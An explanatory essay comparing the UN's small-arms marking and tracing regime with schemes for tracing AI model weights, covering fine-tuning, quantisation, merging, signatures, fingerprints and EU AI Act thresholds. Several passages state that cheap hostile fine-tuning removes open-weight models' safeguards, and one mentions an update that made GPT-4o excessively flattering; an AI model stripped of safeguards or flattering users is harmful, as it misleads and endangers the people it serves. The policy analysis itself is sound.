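# Marking and tracing small arms as a model for tracking AI model weights

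## Why states trace small arms instead of eliminating them, and what model weights are

Small arms and light weapons ("small arms" for short) are portable lethal weapons that fire a projectile by explosive action, from pistols and rifles to light mortars. Governments buy them for their armies and police, and many let civilians own some of them, so states do not try to eliminate them as a class. They try to stop diversion, the passage of a weapon from authorised to unauthorised hands. One of their main tools is tracing, which means following a weapon from its manufacture or import, through its holders, to the point where it became illicit. Tracing requires a mark on the weapon and a record of that mark. The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), usually called the International Tracing Instrument (ITI), sets out how states should mark weapons,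 keep records and answer each other's enquiries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2005.

Model weights, the numbers stored in files that determine what a trained AI model does, seem to pose a similar problem. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep their weights restricted, holding them privately or giving them only to named recipients. A publisher cannot recall weights that have spread, just as a government cannot recall the world's rifles, so marking, record-keeping and tracing are a possible fallback. Whether they would work depends on what weights are and why states designed the small-arms system as they did.

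### A billion firearms

The Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, estimates in *Global Firearms Holdings* that the world had about one billion firearms in 2017. Civilians held 857 million (85 per cent), armed forces 133 million and law enforcement agencies 23 million. The institute still gave these as its current figures in 2026. The figures are rough. For the civilian total, the institute had registration data from 133 of 230 countries and territories, relied on survey results in 56, and warned that much civilian ownership is concealed or hard to identify. Civilians in the United States own about four in ten of all firearms, so the world figure depends heavily on one country.

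The civilian stock grew from 650 million in 2006 to 857 million in 2017, a net gain of nearly 19 million a year. Some of the increase may reflect better counting, but growth is plausible because guns wear out slowly. A rifle kept clean and dry can outlast several owners. The ITI therefore covers old weapons too. It exempts antiques, but no weapon made after 1899 counts as one, so a revolver from 1900 falls under the same rules as a new assault rifle. Even if every factory stopped production tomorrow, the billion guns already in existence would remain for decades.

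States also settled for less than elimination because they want the weapons. Under paragraph 3 of the ITI, states keep their right to "acquire, manufacture, transfer and retain" small arms for self-defence, security and peacekeeping, consistently with the UN Charter. *Connecting the Dots*, a chapter of the Small Arms Survey's 2006 yearbook, describes how the paragraph came about. During the negotiations, some delegations wanted to copy language from an earlier treaty that puts many government transfers outside that treaty's scope. Others objected, and the two sides compromised on paragraph 3, which exempts nothing from tracing and only restates that states have a right to own arms. The paragraph doesn't apply to private owners, whom each country governs by its own law.

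Governments had a second reason to take care of their own stocks. The Small Arms Survey identified leakage from them as a key source of weapons for war zones and the wider illicit market, and many of the stockpiled weapons were unmarked. Illicit weapons usually began as lawful ones, and states were not going to destroy lawful weapons wholesale, so it was useful to know where each one became illicit. The ITI does provide for destroying individual weapons, since states undertake to either mark and record the illicit arms they find or destroy them.

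### Four instruments and two compromises

Most of this system is based on four international agreements. Two are treaties, which legally bind the states that ratify them. The other two are politically binding, meaning that states have publicly promised to follow them but break no law if they don't.

| Instrument | Date | Binding? | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms Protocol | Adopted 2001 | Legally | Illicit making of and trafficking in firearms, their parts and ammunition; marking at manufacture and at import | Many government transfers; weapons that launch from a tube or rail, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles |
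| Programme of Action | July 2001 | Politically | The illicit trade in small arms generally, with commitments on marking, records and tracing | A definition of small arms; detailed standards for tracing |
| International Tracing Instrument (ITI) | December 2005 | Politically | Marking, record-keeping and cooperation in tracing | Ammunition; a firm duty to mark imports |
| Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) | Adopted 2013, in force December 2014 | Legally | International transfers of conventional arms, small arms included | A duty to mark weapons; ownership inside a country |

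At the 2001 conference that produced the Programme of Action, many governments wanted to open talks on a tracing treaty, but the final text only asked the UN to study whether a tracing instrument was feasible. A group of government experts met three times in 2002 and 2003 and agreed that it was. Some members would not endorse a treaty, so the group left negotiators to decide whether the instrument, which became the ITI, would be legally binding. The group also called ammunition part of the small arms problem but gave no guidance on how to mark it.

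The negotiators had six weeks, spread over a year. According to the Small Arms Survey, the United States opposed a treaty throughout, and Egypt, Israel and Japan leaned against one less firmly. The European Union, Latin America and the Caribbean, and sub-Saharan Africa all wanted one. Supporters argued that only a legal duty would make governments change their laws and keep their commitments. Opponents replied that a treaty enters into force late and binds only the states that ratify it, whereas a text adopted by consensus would apply immediately to all UN members, including every producer of small arms. Hardly anyone changed their mind. Late on the last evening, 17 June 2005, the supporters gave up their demand for a treaty, partly to keep the provisions they had won and partly to preserve the practice of deciding by consensus.

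Both sides had a point, but events over the following months slightly favored the side that lost. A political text takes effect immediately on paper, but in the autumn of 2005, weeks before the General Assembly adopted the ITI, many states had still not worked out how to bring their national laws and practices into line with it.

Negotiators split the same way over ammunition, with the United States against including it and the EU in favour. The stated dispute was over the mandate, which covered "small arms and light weapons" without mentioning ammunition. Supporters answered that a UN expert panel had counted ammunition as part of that term in 1997. There was also a technical difficulty, since marking cartridges raises different problems from marking guns and the experts had done nothing to solve them. The compromise was a recommendation that a separate UN process deal with ammunition, plus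 a vague sentence in the preamble about treating all aspects of illicit small arms together. As a result, investigators can use the ITI to ask where a recovered rifle came from, but it doesn't help them if they find only spent cartridges.

During the negotiations, several states wanted to limit the ITI to weapons built to military specifications. Others pointed out that this would exclude most civilian weapons and make the ITI useless against crime, and their view prevailed. Civilians hold 85 per cent of the world's firearms, so the narrower version would probably have had little value.

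### What a weight file contains

A trained language model is a long chain of arithmetic. Software turns the user's text into lists of numbers, and each layer of the model transforms a list and passes it on. In its simplest form a layer computes

y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list, W is a large table of weights, b is a short list of further weights, and f is a simple fixed function. Training consists of adjusting W and b, in every layer, a very large number of times until the outputs improve. Then the developer stops and saves them.

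A model download consists mostly of tables of weights. It also includes a small configuration file, which lists the number and size of the layers, and a vocabulary file, which matches pieces of text to numbers. Nobody can tell what the model will do by reading the tables, the way a programmer can by reading a program. One has to run the model to find out.

A model's weights can fit on a cheap portable drive. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion weights (the "27B" in its name). At two bytes per weight, they take up about 54 gigabytes. Copying the files produces an exact duplicate, leaves the original in place, and leaves no trace in either copy. Anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model offline without the publisher's knowledge. The same is true of restricted weights, except that fewer people have had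 the chance to copy them.

### How one model becomes another

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them. The original is then called the base model and the result a derivative. Three common methods alter the weights, and a fourth passes on a model's abilities without changing its weights.

Fine-tuning is further training on new material. The user shows the model examples, measures its error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After many such steps the model may write better Korean or answer medical questions in a house style. It may also stop refusing requests. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* summarizes the American argument over whether developers should publish their most advanced weights. Opponents fear that users will fine-tune models for purposes the developers never intended, and that the safeguards will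 disappear once the weights are public.

A variant that needs less computing power leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The user keeps a table W fixed, trains two thin tables, A and B, and runs the model with W + AB. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with an inner width of 16 together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. People often publish the adapter by itself. It contains none of the base model's numbers and is useless without them.

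Quantisation shrinks the files by rounding the weights. The user picks a step size s, replaces each weight w with the whole number nearest to w/s, and multiplies that number by s when the model runs. With a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.237 is stored as 5 and becomes 0.25 when the model runs. At four bits per weight, the 54 gigabytes above become about 13.5, so the model fits on hardware with much less memory. The model behaves nearly as before, although almost every weight has changed.

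In merging, a user combines two or more models with the same layout, most simply by taking a weighted average, W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for some α between 0 and 1. This tends to work when the models derive from the same base model. The merged model has more than one parent, possibly from unconnected publishers, and making it requires no training.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Unlike the other methods, distillation transfers no weights from the old model to the new one, which may have a different size and layout. The developer needs access only to the first model's answers, not its weights. This is comparable to a gunsmith measuring a competitor's rifle and building a similar one, except that distillation can be done through a website.

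### How far weights have spread

Most open weights are distributed through hosting platforms, of which Hugging Face is the best known. It hosted more than two million public models in 2025, according to its spring review (Hugging Face, 2026). The total had passed three million by the end of November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026). Users added about two million repositories in the first ten months of that year, including datasets and small applications.

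Use is far more concentrated than those totals suggest. About half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular, 0.01 per cent of the total, account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. A few hundred publishers could therefore cover about half of all downloads by marking their weights at the source. The other half would be harder to cover. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, and Hugging Face describes many of them as intermediaries who quantise, adapt and redistribute other people's base models, so a user may well get a well-known model from someone other than its original developer.

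The best figures for downloads by model family come from the platform's August 2026 report. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* cites its figure of 2,045 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in the year to date, and notes that Alibaba claims three billion, nearly 50% more. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. None of these figures counts the copies in existence, whereas the firearms estimate, though shaky, is at least an attempt to count objects. The platform's figures leave out copies that users share privately or download from other sites, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope, and automated systems that repeatedly download the same small model inflate the totals.

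Counts of derivatives are better evidence of ancestry. According to Constellation Research, the same August report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, and 82,506 of Google's models. That puts Meta's total at about 58,000, so Qwen alone has slightly more derivatives than Google and Meta combined. By the end of November, the Qwen figure had passed 170,000. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 on the measures that Lambert and Brand (2026) compiled for about 1,500 leading open models, and the gap has since widened.

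Of 1,845 models that accounts based in South Korea published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 per cent had a Chinese base model, 35.9 per cent an American one and 14.9 per cent a Korean one. In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2 per cent and the American share 79.5 per cent. The figures come from a Korean think tank, as reported in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publicising them. They are consistent with Hugging Face's own counts, but they cover only one country's developers and are weak evidence about the rest of the world.

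All such figures also depend on how one identifies a derivative. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August. Some developers also release models without advertising their origin. In March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding, as the country's largest model. Outsiders had to look in its configuration files to learn that it was based on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports the case and adds that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Qwen.

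Cases like these make governments unlikely to treat open weights as contraband, because states themselves want to hold, adapt and in some cases make them, as they do rifles. Washington has debated for months whether to ban or restrict Chinese models, and whether American developers should publish their best weights. An article in Just Security argues that restricting American releases would not slow Chinese developers and would steer everyone else towards their models. That may be right, but it concerns future releases, and governments can no longer prevent the release of weights already on a few million disks. A tracing scheme for those weights would also need both China and the United States, given where the base models come from. Negotiators would then face the same choice as in 2005, between a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it and a weaker promise that includes all the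 producers.

Delay matters more in tracing model weights than in tracing rifles. A government that marks its old rifles ten years late can still trace them for most of their working life. Weight files do not wear out, but interest in a new model typically peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. Most of the copying is therefore over before a slow regulator begins to act.

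Engineers have three kinds of identifier for model weights. A signature is cryptographic evidence that a file is exactly the one its publisher issued. An embedded fingerprint is a mark that somebody puts into the weights to recognise the model later. An intrinsic fingerprint is a feature that training leaves in the model without anyone adding it, and that can identify the model. A signature cannot identify derivatives, because fine-tuning, quantisation and merging all produce a different file. Both kinds of fingerprint are intended to identify a model even after such changes.

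States designed the small-arms tracing procedure for objects that are in one place at a time. A rifle has one serial number and one holder, who can lose it, and if it is stolen, the holder no longer has it. An open-weight model exists in an unknown number of identical copies. Any holder can modify a copy overnight, and the owner still has the model after a theft. Applying the procedure to model weights therefore requires working out which steps depend on the item being a physical object and which would also work for a file.

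## Deciding what a trace must establish and what counts as the item

A tracing scheme needs agreement on what counts as the item and what a trace must establish before marking begins. The ITI defines both in paragraphs 4 to 6, and paragraph 10 specifies which part of a weapon carries its identity. All of these choices are harder for model weights.

### What states agreed to trace

Paragraph 4 of the ITI separates small arms from light weapons by how many people use them. Small arms are "broadly speaking" those for individual use, such as pistols and assault rifles. Light weapons are those for a crew of two or three, including mortars with a calibre under 100 millimetres. The definition also covers anything that can be "readily" converted to fire, so a blank-firing pistol that a hobbyist could convert with a drill counts as a small arm even before anyone converts it.

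A tracing scheme for weights that borrowed the ITI's conversion clause would have to classify models by what they can do after modification. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack at release and comply after an evening of fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed the defences against such tampering. When outsiders test them, the best hold for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most capable open-weight models are therefore readily convertible in the ITI's sense, but few developers measure what their models can do after such tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

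Under paragraph 5, a trace stops at the point where the weapon became illicit. A successful trace ends with the last lawful holder, or with whoever first passed the weapon on unlawfully, and doesn't extend to the person who fired it. A state may ask others for help tracing a weapon only if it found the weapon on its own territory and considers it illicit, so whether a trace can begin depends on what counts as illicit.

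Paragraph 6 lists five grounds, any one of which is enough.

| A weapon is illicit if | The same ground for weights would need |
|---|---|
| The law of the state where it turns up treats it as illicit | A national ban on a model or a type of model |
| Someone transferred it in breach of a Security Council arms embargo | An embargo that covers weights |
| It lacks the marks that the ITI requires | A duty on developers to mark their models |
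| Someone made or assembled it without a licence | A licence requirement for training or altering models |
| Someone transferred it without a licence or authorisation | A theft or leak of restricted weights, with a law against it |

The ground about missing marks is unusual because it depends only on the object. An officer can apply it to an unmarked rifle without knowing who made the rifle or how it travelled. Without this ground, the holder could answer that nobody can show where the weapon came from. The drawback is that an unmarked weapon qualifies for a trace, but the tracer has almost nothing to work with.

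A government that applied the same rule to existing model weights would probably make most of them illicit immediately, including models that its own ministries use. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading publishers and found no mention of methods for establishing a model's provenance. Some of those publishers may have marked their models without reporting it.

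### One part stands for the whole weapon

Gun owners replace worn or broken parts, sometimes with parts from another manufacturer, so a rifle identified by its barrel would get a new identity whenever the barrel was changed. Paragraph 10 of the ITI therefore directs states to have the unique mark put on an essential or structural component whose destruction would leave the weapon permanently inoperable. Its example is the frame or receiver, the body that houses the firing mechanism and to which the other parts attach. The ITI also encourages marks on the barrel, slide or cylinder to help identify those parts, but the record will still match the weapon if an armourer replaces all of them.

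This rule is hard to apply to modular weapons, which are designed so that users can quickly swap components and fire ammunition of several calibres. More than one component may have a serial number, so after a few swaps a rifle can carry numbers that don't match. An officer who records the wrong one will ask another government about a different gun. The ITI doesn't define modular weapons, so it gives no guidance on which number identifies the weapon.

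A UN group of technical experts discussed the problem in New York on 4 and 5 June 2026. Its chair, Sierra Leone's ambassador Michael Imran Kanu, summarised the discussion at a meeting that the United Nations (2026) transcribed automatically. Some states suggested requiring manufacturers to designate a "primary control component" that would carry the serial number. Only that number would create a record in national databases. Manufacturers would also supply every calibre configuration for the reference tables that police use to identify firearms. Another suggestion was that all manufacturers of components for the same model should follow one marking protocol.

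States disagreed about marking the secondary parts. These marks help when police find a part by itself, but they also cause the mismatches. The proposal for a control component keeps the logic of paragraph 10 and makes the manufacturer choose the part, which seems the right fix. It is still some way from becoming a rule, though. Kanu issued the summary on his own responsibility, not as a consensus text. The group next meets in 2028, and its agreed recommendations are due by the 2030 review conference.

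A gun manufacturer can designate the receiver as the control component because the weapon won't fire without it. A weight file has no equivalent part that every later user must keep intact, since quantisation and merging can change almost every number and still leave a working model. The closest substitute would be a feature spread so widely through the weights that nobody could remove it without ruining the model, which is what designers of embedded fingerprints aim for.

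### Three questions about weights

People who want weights to be traceable may have any of three questions in mind, and each needs its own scheme.

One purpose of a trace is to find who leaked a model. A developer gives restricted weights to a few recipients, and a copy later appears on a public site. This case is the closest to a rifle trace because the item is a single copy that passed into unauthorised hands at a particular moment. To find that moment, the developer must make each recipient's copy detectably different and keep a list of who received which. If all the copies are identical, the developer can at most list the suspects, who include its own staff.

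A trace may also need to establish which base model an altered or unnamed model came from, as outsiders wanted to know about Rakuten AI 3.0. Here the item is a whole model family, so every copy of the base model should share an identifying feature that survives fine-tuning, quantisation and merging. Marking each copy separately doesn't help when a million people download the same file. Casper and colleagues pair the question "What model is this?" with a second one about how the model has been modified since its release. The trace can correctly identify more than one model, since a merged model has several parents, but it does not identify who is responsible. The methods they reviewed mostly assume a single parent and do not measure how much each of several parents contributed.

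A firearms examiner also has to identify a weapon's make and model before anyone can look up its serial number. A trace of open weights may be able to establish only the equivalent of make and model.

The last question is who misused a model. Here investigators want to trace an act, and they often start with an output, such as a fraudulent email, and no weight file. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check its customers' identities and monitor what they do. As Casper and colleagues note, nobody can do this centrally for open-weight models. Learning which open model wrote the email narrows the search very little, because an unknown number of people have the same files.

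The ITI doesn't try to answer the misuse question. A lawful owner who shoots someone with a properly marked and licensed rifle has committed a crime, but the rifle meets none of the five grounds unless national law makes it illicit. Once the trace ends, detectives continue the investigation. A proposal that promises marks on open weights will identify the people who misuse them therefore promises more than states have ever asked of serial numbers.

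### Published weights have no point of diversion

Tracing under the ITI aims to find the point at which a weapon passed from authorised to unauthorised hands. Leaked weights have such a point, but weights that a developer lawfully published for everyone do not, because the developer authorised every download in advance. Even a complete register of holders would list only authorised recipients, and a trace would lead back one step to the publisher, whose name was already on the download page.

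In practice, the publisher can't create such a moment afterwards by withdrawing permission. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it was able to restore the earlier version because the model ran on its own service. It can't do this for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

A holder who breaks the terms of a model's licence may make their later use of it illicit, but the file stays the same, so examining the weights cannot reveal the breach. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence expressly forbade it. If the allegations are true, a permitted use became a forbidden one, but an identical copy held by someone else would still be lawful. The ITI's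 ground on unauthorised transfers also refers to authorisation by a national authority, and a company's terms of use are a private matter unless a government gives them legal force. Many open licences leave little to breach anyway because, according to Özcan and colleagues, licences such as MIT and Apache deal mainly with copyright and redistribution and do not restrict particular applications.

A safety rule, such as a ban on stripping a model's safeguards and publishing the result, would work better because the offence would have a date and an offender, and the illicit file would differ from the lawful one. The nearest small-arms parallel is the unlicensed workshop that converts blank-firing pistols. Almost everyone would consider some derivatives illicit. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child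 sexual abuse material. There is also a firearms precedent for outlawing files. According to Kanu's summary, some states now criminalise distributing, downloading and possessing blueprints for weapons.

So the reply does supply the missing moment, at least for derivatives made for an illegal purpose. But finding the person responsible is harder for a derivative than for a converted pistol. The pistol may still bear its factory number, and the factory's records may lead to a dealer and a buyer one or two steps from the workshop that converted it. A derivative may still carry identifying features of its base model, but these lead to a publisher who did nothing wrong. No list of buyers connects the publisher to the modifier, who also has the strongest reason to leave no mark.

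Such a strict rule would also make offenders of some people who meant no harm. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often failed to detect it. A rule that required intent would be fairer, but investigators would have to find evidence of intent outside the weights.

### When a derivative becomes a new model

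A rule about derivatives needs a test for when one model has become another. For guns, the receiver is a rough test, since records treat a new receiver with a new number as a new weapon. The most developed legal test for models is in the European Union, whose AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The Commission presumes a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

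The European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds its general abilities. It remains the same model whatever the original provider later does to it, before or after release. The Commission took this broad view because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. A pre-training run is a reasonable unit for the ancestry question too. Such runs are expensive and comparatively few, and developers must already notify the Commission of the largest, those expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

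Someone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave that figure in the spring of 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the model is in the Act's highest category, "systemic risk". A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data.

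The law firms read the test less mechanically than the FAQ does. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats one-third as an indication of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The Commission says that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The one-third figure is therefore current guidance but not settled law, although the Commission has been able to fine providers who break the underlying rules since August 2026.

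A small calculation shows how high the bar is. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight for each token, or short piece of text. Fine-tuning a model of 27 billion weights on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each then takes

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 40,000 times the compute this job used, and the real threshold for a model of that size would normally be higher still. Yet a job this small can remove a model's safeguards. Merging involves no training, so a merged model would never count as new on compute alone, whatever it could do. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

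This is a defensible way to allocate paperwork, since a low threshold would have turned many of the hobbyists who publish derivatives into regulated providers. But it is a poor test for tracing, because it measures effort rather than what the effort changed. It also produces records only for the rare modifications above the threshold, while a tracer would want a short note from every modifier about what they started from and what they did.

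Responsibility is less clear below the one-third threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible for the modified model, even though it had no part in the modification, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. If that exception is broad, it could cover most modified models, since modifiers commonly publish under their own names. CMS takes a narrower view of a related case, in which a company sells a product built on someone else's model under its own brand. In CMS's view, the company takes on no duties as a model provider if it does only modest fine-tuning. Under either reading, the derivative still descends from the same base, so a tracing scheme should record ancestry separately from legal responsibility and not reset it at the threshold.

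### One seized server

Suppose police raid an office that has been sending fake invoices to small companies. They seize a server holding an unnamed 13.5-gigabyte language model that the gang used to write the emails.

Examiners start with ancestry because the other questions depend on it. The configuration file indicates 27 billion weights at four bits each. A lineage test, which checks statistically whether one model descends from another, links the file to a well-known open-weight model. Someone has fine-tuned that model on sample scam letters and quantised it. The police can name the base model and its publisher. Under the Commission's test, the fine-tuning is tens of thousands of times below the threshold for a new model.

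There is no leaker to trace, because the gang or its supplier downloaded the base model with the publisher's permission. If the law forbids building models for fraud, the fine-tuned version became illicit when somebody trained it, but neither the base model's fingerprint nor the publisher's records will show who did.

Suppose instead that the base model was restricted and its developer had given forty hospitals each a copy with its own embedded fingerprint. If the fingerprint survived the fine-tuning and the rounding, the developer can match it to one hospital, and the police have a point of diversion much like that of a stolen rifle. They still don't know whether an employee sold the copy or an intruder took it.

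The police answer the misuse question in the ordinary way, from the server's login records, the office lease and the bank accounts that received the money. In the open-weight version, the weights add nothing to this evidence. In the restricted version, the hospital's name gives detectives a second lead, which may take them to whoever supplied the gang. If the police had intercepted the emails but never found the server, they would have had no weights file to examine in either version, only the wording of the messages.

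## Marking the item when it is made

In the example of the forty hospitals, the police got a name only because the developer had marked each copy before sending it out. Guns are also easiest to mark before they leave the factory, and the ITI's main marking duty applies at that stage. Under paragraph 8, states undertake to require every new weapon to carry a unique mark giving the manufacturer's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number. They may instead use simple geometric symbols combined with a code, as long as every state can recognise the country of manufacture from the mark. The ITI encourages but doesn't require marks for the year of manufacture, model and calibre.

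The country marked on a weapon shows an investigator which government to ask. The manufacturer's name leads that government to the right factory records, and the serial number leads to one entry in them. Small Arms Survey's *The Method behind the Mark* treats marking as part of record-keeping because the mark links one weapon to one record.

Some weapons need marks after they are made. A government that passes a gun from its own stocks to civilians has to add a mark identifying the country if the gun has no traceable mark. Paragraph 8 also covers weapons that armies and police forces already held in 2005, although the marks on these may be less complete than those on new guns.

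### Why an import mark shortens a trace

The ITI also asks importing countries to add a simple mark showing the country and, where possible, the year of import. *Shedding a Light on Firearms Marking* (Arancibia, Boyce and de Pedro, 2024), a working paper from the UN's disarmament centre for Latin America and the Caribbean, shows a Taurus pistol with both kinds of mark. The factory in Brazil stamped it with the serial number ACE910404, and a later mark records its import by Ghana's armed forces.

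Suppose police in a third country seize that pistol. Without the import mark, they would have to ask Brazil, where officials would look for the sale in the manufacturer's records and then for the export. Only after Brazil replied could the police ask Ghana what happened next. With the mark, the police can write to Ghana at once. Brazil doesn't have to search for the records, and the trace can continue even if Brazil has lost them or doesn't answer.

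The rule on import marks is useful, but it is one of the weakest in the ITI. States need to require these marks only "to the extent possible", and the ITI exempts temporary imports and museum pieces. The Small Arms Survey (2006) called the failure to make import marks mandatory a key weakness. The United Kingdom, for example, reported to the UN in 2016 that it didn't require them. Some countries don't legally require marking at all, according to *The International Tracing Instrument* (2018), a report by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Cost may explain the reluctance to require import marks, because somebody has to unpack and mark guns that are already assembled. Some importing countries avoid this by having the manufacturer apply the import mark at the factory.

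### Stamping and laser engraving

Paragraph 7 lets each state choose its marking method, but requires marks to be on an exposed surface, conspicuous without tools, easy to recognise and read, durable and, "as far as technically possible, recoverable". A recoverable mark is one that a laboratory can restore after someone has ground it off.

The last requirement is the main reason to prefer one method over another. All the major methods either deform the metal or remove some of it, according to a Small Arms Survey research note. Stamping presses the characters into the surface with a die and disturbs the crystal structure underneath, to as much as six times the depth of the stamp. A stamp 0.2 mm deep may therefore leave traces for another millimetre or so below the mark. A laser burns metal away and leaves only a thin heated layer below the groove, which earlier research put at 0.002 to 0.025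 mm, so a criminal who grinds slightly deeper than the mark will destroy the evidence. MOSAIC, the UN's collection of good practice on small arms, recommends stamping at manufacture, to a depth of at least 0.2 mm.

Erased laser marks can be recovered more often than many examiners assume. Arancibia and colleagues engraved metal plates with a laser, ground the marks until they were invisible, and etched the surface with chemicals to bring them back. They recovered 51 of the 52 marks that had been at least 0.2 mm deep, some only in part, but only one of the four that had been 0.12 mm deep. Examiners restore about a third of obliterated stamped marks, but this comparison doesn't show that laser marking is better, because the researchers stopped grinding when the marks disappeared and a criminal might grind deeper. The researchers call their study preliminary.

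Lasers can also mark a gun that is already assembled, because they don't touch it, and they work on polymer frames, which stamping doesn't suit. Their software generates consecutive serial numbers and can record them automatically. An entry-level laser costs $40,000 to $48,000, against $5,500 to $7,000 for a stamping machine, but for a factory that marks tens of thousands of guns a year, the laser may cost a dollar or less per gun. A small country that marks a few hundred imports would probably do better with a stamping machine.

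Polymer frames are a problem for either method, because heat melts the material and restores the marks only about half the time, and then only briefly. MOSAIC recommends putting the number on a metal plate embedded in the frame. UNIDIR lists polymer frames among the four subjects for the UN technical expert group that met in June 2026.

National rules can require much less than the UN advises. The *Firearms Verification Overview*, guidance from the American firearms bureau ATF, sets a minimum depth of 0.003 inches (less than 0.08 mm) for marks such as the country of origin on guns imported into the United States since January 2002.

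The Small Arms Survey recommends stamping serial numbers on metal parts and adding covert marks whenever possible. Covert marks repeat the same information in hard-to-reach places, such as the extractor, where a criminal may overlook them. AI developers have a similar pair of tools, a signature that anyone can check and a hidden fingerprint that only the owner knows about.

### Signing the files

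A signature depends on a hash, a short code that a fixed formula computes from a file's contents. A given file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with that hash. The usual formula, SHA-256, produces 256 bits (0s and 1s) whether the file is one page or 54 gigabytes.

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Software computes a hash for each file in the model, including the weights and the configuration, and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else holds. To verify a download, the user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's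 public key. If both checks pass, the files are the ones that the key's holder signed.

Google released the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025, together with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed each of its own models in its NGC catalogue just before publishing it, and it claims to be the first major model hub to do so, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, a Google platform for sharing models and data, tried a more automatic method. Its prototype signs each model during upload under the uploader's account and records the signing in a log, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). The prototype has been tried on only one platform and is some way from general use, but the method would let users tell a real Meta account from an impostor's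 without any extra work by Meta.

A signature is much harder to forge than a serial number, which anyone with a punch can copy. But a valid signature shows only which key signed the weights, not who made them. A thief could sign stolen weights with his own key, and the signature would pass the check. Nor does a signature show whether the model is safe. Because the signature is a separate file, anyone who passes on the weights can leave it out, and the model will run just as well.

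A publisher can issue a separate signature for a model years after releasing it, which makes every existing exact copy verifiable. No gun mark has this advantage, because an army that wants to mark its old rifles has to handle each one.

### What happens when one number changes

If a user changes a single weight out of 27 billion, say from 0.237 to 0.238, about half of the 256 bits in the hash will change. The new hash is no closer to the old one than the hash of an unrelated file. Hash functions are designed this way because one that gave similar hashes to similar files would be easier to cheat. But as a result, when a check fails, a tracer can't tell whether the file is a lightly rounded copy of a famous model or something unrelated.

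Many users run quantised copies, so the publisher's signature often doesn't cover what is on their machines. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for running quantised models on personal computers. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantisation and get the same file, bit for bit. In every case the missing item was the software environment, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings, for which the format has no field.

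Most of this gap comes from incomplete record-keeping. For 148 of the repositories, outsiders could still obtain the original weights and any calibration data. In a trial on four repositories, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the main quantised files. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing technical details, they matched seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. A single compiler setting made the results identical on all the platforms they tested, but worsened a standard measure of how well a model predicts text by 0.06 per cent.

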